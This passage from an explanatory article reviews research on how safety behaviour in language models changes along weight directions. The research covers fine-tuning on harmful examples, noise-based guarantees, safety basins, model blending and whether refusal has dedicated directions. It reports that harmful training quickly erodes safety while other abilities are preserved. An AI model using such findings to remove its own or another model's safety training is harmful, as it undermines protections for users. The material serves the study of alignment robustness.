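of its length in those directions, or 0.04%. Training can push a model in them much more efficiently. Chen and colleagues found that even a short move in the worst direction they could find destroyed all the abilities they tested, including safety.

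Their measurements along fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction to an official long-document version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like a random one. The direction from training on a general set of instructions had a narrower basin with sharper edges. When they trained on harmful examples, safety fell quickly along the resulting direction, while performance on maths, coding and general knowledge held up.

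Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. If a model stays safe 90% of the time under random noise of standard deviation σ in every weight, then after its weights move a distance d, the model with noise is still safe at least

Φ(1.28 − d/σ)

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 50% at d = 1.28σ. In a model with 7 billion weights, however, the noise itself has a total length of about 84,000σ, so the guarantee runs down to a coin toss after about one 65,000th of that distance. It is valid, but far too weak to certify a realistic blend.

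A model may tolerate larger weight changes along the line between the base and its safety-trained version than in many other directions. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaMA2-7B-chat stayed safe over a much longer distance along this line than along directions learned from harmful examples, a pattern the paper calls a "narrow safety basin". This fits the flat stretch near LLaMA2's chat version, although the safe range towards the base must end somewhere. Moving past the safety-trained model, away from the base, can severely impair ability. At λ = 2, Gemma-3-12B passed only 10% of the IFEval test.

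The paper's evidence about angles is less convincing. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the safety-training direction and the harmful ones, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and concludes that harmful training is unusually close to perpendicular to safety training. But two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights should have a similarity of about 0.00001. The reported random value is nearly 900 times that, so it can't be a baseline for the whole model, though it might make sense for smaller parts of it.

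A model can also return to its base's behaviour without its weights moving straight back towards the base. In experiments by Bach and colleagues, the examples with the largest gradients made the model's predictions more like the base's, but their gradients pointed only weakly towards the base, and only in some of the last layer's weights.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

If a small, separate set of directions controlled refusal, a developer could leave those directions alone and blend everything else. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety does depend mainly on a few highly sensitive directions. Near a safety-trained model, they approximate the loss of safety from a weight change Δθ as

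½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where the matrix F measures how strongly the model's answers to safety-related prompts respond to each direction. They prove that ordinary training can begin almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still curve into them. Under their assumptions, the early loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

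The same approximation gives the λ² rule for a blend of the models before and after such training, as it did for rewards, so the halfway blend loses a quarter as much safety as the fully trained model. The medical blend of Farn and colleagues did better still, keeping only about 8% of the unsafe answers that training added. The two figures need not match, because the theory is about the probability of ideal answers, not the percentage of unsafe ones.

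In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions. This part made the maths model better at maths and the harmful model more harmful than an equally large part in random directions did. When they trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and removed the main directions from the weight change, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

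The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Springer and colleagues define their directions by how strongly the answers respond, while Ponkshe and colleagues define theirs by how far training moved the weights. Safety could also depend on a few sensitive directions that other abilities also use. In that case, reducing the instruct model's share would weaken refusal and usefulness through the same weight changes, although the two could still fade at different values of λ. At λ = 0.9, Gemma still followed instructions almost as well as its instruct parent but had lost about two thirds of that parent's advantage on ToxiGen.
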